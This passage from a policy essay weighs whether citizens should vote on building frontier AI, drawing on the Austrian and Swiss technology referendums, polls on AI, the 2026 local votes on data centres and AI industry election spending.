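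Lovely asks whether the public of any country would choose to build such a technology. He also asks whether a citizens' assembly, or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He compares Amodei to a hypothetical entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

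Lovely is confident that people would refuse, but his argument does not depend on it, because if they approved, Amodei would have the mandate he now lacks. For the argument to work, people must be asked a question they can answer, and inspectors must be able to enforce the answer. A question about "systems meant to replace human labour" is a poor one, because a company can always deny that it means to replace anyone, and a model that replaces a translator may also help a doctor read scans.

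Voting on whether to build a system before deciding how to govern it can also produce a misleading result. Suppose that of 100 voters, 35 want the system whatever the rules, 35 never want it, and 30 would accept it only under strict safety rules. The system loses by 65 to 35 if they vote before anyone has written the rules, but wins by the same margin if the proposal includes strict ones. Voters therefore need to know roughly how a system would be governed before they decide whether it should exist.

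### Should people vote on inventions?

A Townhall columnist argued the opposite the same month, writing that fear outweighs everything else when people vote on something new, and that most people cannot imagine what does not exist yet. Henry Ford supposedly said that his customers would have asked for faster horses if he had asked what they wanted. On this view, markets show what people want without requiring them to predict anything. The columnist also argues that a vote can make a decision legitimate but not competent, and that an economy depends on competence.

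Markets reflect what people want for themselves, which may differ from what they want for everyone. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 50 percent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57 percent said it was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These answers are compatible. Someone who pays for a chatbot to keep up with her colleagues may wish that none of them had one, but her subscription shows only that she wants one for herself.

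The columnist also writes that democracy is for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. This is a sensible test, and it rules out votes on most inventions. But a company that expects its product to replace most human work is seeking an unusual amount of power, so the test seems to allow a vote on frontier AI.

A better objection than the fear of novelty is that a ban, like a regulator's delay, harms people who never find out. If an AI system would have found a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year, a two-year ban would lead to 100,000 deaths. Supporters of superintelligence hope that it would cure diseases and end scarcity. A Kenyan with no doctor nearby needs this more than healthy voters in rich countries do, but would have no vote in an American referendum.

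The losses to patients from banning an AI system could be very large, and voters ought to hear about them. But the same patients would also suffer if the system caused a disaster, so whoever decides should compare the two risks carefully. A narrow ban could forbid systems that improve themselves while letting researchers go on using specialised AI to design drugs, though nobody knows how many of the hoped-for cures would need the more capable systems.

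A majority might also take something valuable from a minority. For example, voters who dislike AI could forbid a tool that describes photographs to blind people. Constitutional rights offer some protection, since a court could strike down a ban that cut disabled people off from such tools without good reason. A ban on training superintelligence would less clearly violate anyone's rights. Researchers might appeal to freedom of inquiry, but democracies already limit research on embryos and human subjects.

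Finally, a ban may move development abroad. This objection is usually made about China, but development could equally move to a friendly democracy with looser laws. A country that bans AI development avoids its local effects, such as the demand for electricity, but not the effects of models released elsewhere. A ban in one country therefore gives much less protection against the dangers of those models, and its supporters should admit this before anyone votes.

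Most of these objections are stronger against a permanent ban on a whole technology than against a limited one. Voters could decide that no company may train a system able to do most of the work of building its successor until a regulator is satisfied that people can shut it down. Development of less capable systems would continue. Voters could also let the ban expire after three years unless they renewed it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is partly limited in this way. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligence outright but pause other advanced AI only until federal safety rules exist.

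### An unused power station and a five-year ban

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The next month parliament forbade nuclear power stations unless a referendum approved them, and in 1999 it wrote the ban into the constitution.

Some people voted no for reasons unrelated to nuclear power. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, which gave his opponents another reason to vote against the plant. He stayed in office and won the general election six months later.

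Austria remained rich and went on inventing things, but the vote had bad consequences. The country had already paid for the finished station, which it never used. A coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr supplied some of the missing electricity and burned coal until 2019. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the Chernobyl disaster. The objection about invisible victims was correct in this case, because the people harmed by Dürnrohr's smoke could not know that it had harmed them.

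Opposition to nuclear power hardened after Chernobyl in 1986, and today no major Austrian party wants to bring it back. Supporters of the referendum can fairly say that a narrow majority made a choice that later voters came to share. But rejecting nuclear power at home did not protect Austrians from Chernobyl's fallout, and dangers from abroad would be a much bigger problem with AI models, which people can copy and use anywhere.

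On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, with 55.7 percent in favour and a majority in every canton. Research and imports stayed legal. A government-funded research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm from the crops to health or the environment, but Parliament still extended the ban. It has done so several times, and the ban is still in force after 21 years.

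The cost was probably small, because few of the available crops suited Swiss farms. But critics of moratoriums can reasonably say that this one outlived the uncertainty that had justified it. In 1990, 54.5 percent of Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear power stations, but in 2003 about 58 percent refused to extend it. That extension needed a public vote, whereas parliament renewed the ban on crops by itself. A time limit seems to work better when a ban ends unless voters themselves renew it.

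Swiss voters have also chosen to allow new technology. In 1998, two-thirds of them voted against an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms. The Swiss vote on national questions up to four times a year, more often than people almost anywhere else, yet Switzerland ranked first in the UN's Global Innovation Index every year from 2011 to 2025. This counts against the claim that a society that votes on new technologies will stop inventing, though it does not show that voting helps innovation, because few of those votes were about inventions.

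Austria's mistake was to vote on its nuclear plant after building it. A vote on a frontier model would likewise be most useful before training. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent the money and has a strong reason to fight for its release, and someone may already have stolen a copy.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, organised a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Statement does not define buy-in or give a way to measure it.

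At the same time, the Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, which the institute describes as fast, unregulated development.

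According to Transformer, the 64 percent consists of 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who said only after confirmation that it can be made safe. Those groups agree today but would vote differently if there were convincing evidence of safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, went much further than the poll, claiming that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose fast, unregulated development, including people who want regulated development and people with no opinion.

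Answers to more general questions about AI in 2026 polls look milder. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent that its pace was about right and 8 percent that it was too slow.

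One person could give all of these answers without contradicting herself. A teacher who wants companies to slow down, and to build nothing superhuman until it is safe, belongs to the majority in each poll. A campaigner could cite the polls to show that most Americans oppose superhuman AI, and a company could cite them to show that hardly anyone wants to stop AI. The campaigner's claim is about a system that does not exist yet, while the company's is about AI in general, including the translation app on the teacher's phone.

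The options a poll offers also matter. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and two in ten chose rapid progress. Many people told CBS that they wanted both, but the Fox question did not offer that option. Wording does not always make a difference, though. In 2023 YouGov described a pause on some AI development in three ways, one of which included an opposing argument, and support stayed between 58 and 61 percent.

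Concern about AI is well established and has grown. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, while only 9 percent were more excited. But the people surveyed were not making a decision. They heard no evidence or opposing witnesses, gave up nothing by answering, and could ask for a slower pace in one question and a lead over China in the next. When voters in Texas spent a weekend deliberating, some of their opinions shifted by around 40 points. A poll on AI cannot show which opinions would hold after similar deliberation.

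A referendum forces people to choose, but they may choose without much thought. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, fears that AI will make this worse. A campaign can already use AI to draft a legally sound initiative, find the people most likely to sign it, and send every voter a different argument, so voters never share a common debate. He proposes a compulsory cooling-off period with moderated public debates after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. A referendum on AI would need this more than most, because some of the campaigners would own the AI tools used in the campaign.

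### Data centres on the ballot

The nearest thing to a public vote on AI in 2026 was a series of local votes on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on 3 November, and that 40 of the results favoured new limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require extra review of industrial projects. Hickok and Rotenberg's count of 46 out of 47 covers the whole year up to then, as Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) makes clear. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

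Ohio voted on more measures than any other state. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives unofficial results, including these:

| Place | Measure | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Granville | Ban on all data centres | 82% |
| Trenton | Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Perry | Developers who want tax breaks must back their promises with a bond | 87% |
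| Grove City | Citywide vote on each very large development | 54.6% |

Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that sets a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The article's headline is exaggerated, since the votes were local and many set limits short of a ban.

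Many of these voters therefore chose thresholds and time limits over a complete ban. The National Law Review notes that critics find the 25-megawatt threshold hard to measure and think it relies on outdated data about the size of data centres. A legal limit on the computing power used to train a model would face similar complaints within a year or two.

The measures were about buildings, which people had local reasons to oppose. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A voter who opposes a data centre in Trenton may be happy for a company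 to train the same model in Texas.

AI and data centres are still connected in voters' minds. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Those voters opposed a data centre nearby, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Hickok and Rotenberg describe the same question as being about "AI and data centers". If that is how it was worded, the answers don't show which of the two these voters had in mind.

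The votes will probably slow data centre construction more than AI development. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think other projects may move to different states. According to the National Law Review, existing data centres are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build, so the limits may help companies that built early.

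### What the AI companies' money bought

People and companies in the AI industry also spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules for AI and spent at least $54 million. Public First wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's group Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic.

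Much of this money paid for adverts about other subjects. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about issues such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an advert, funded by the AI industry, that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Someone who voted for her for that reason was not deciding anything about AI, though the group that paid for the advert presumably hoped her victory would affect decisions about it.

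It is unclear from the results what the money achieved. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In June Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman then dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

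Money seems to have mattered least where people voted directly on the question. Capital B reports that the campaign group Data Center Resistance claims technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1. The group has an obvious interest in that figure, and the true ratio may have been far lower, but the industry lost almost every vote.

The industry is in a stronger position in Congress, where many people can block a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act became law, the same rules would make it just as hard for a later Congress to lift the ban.
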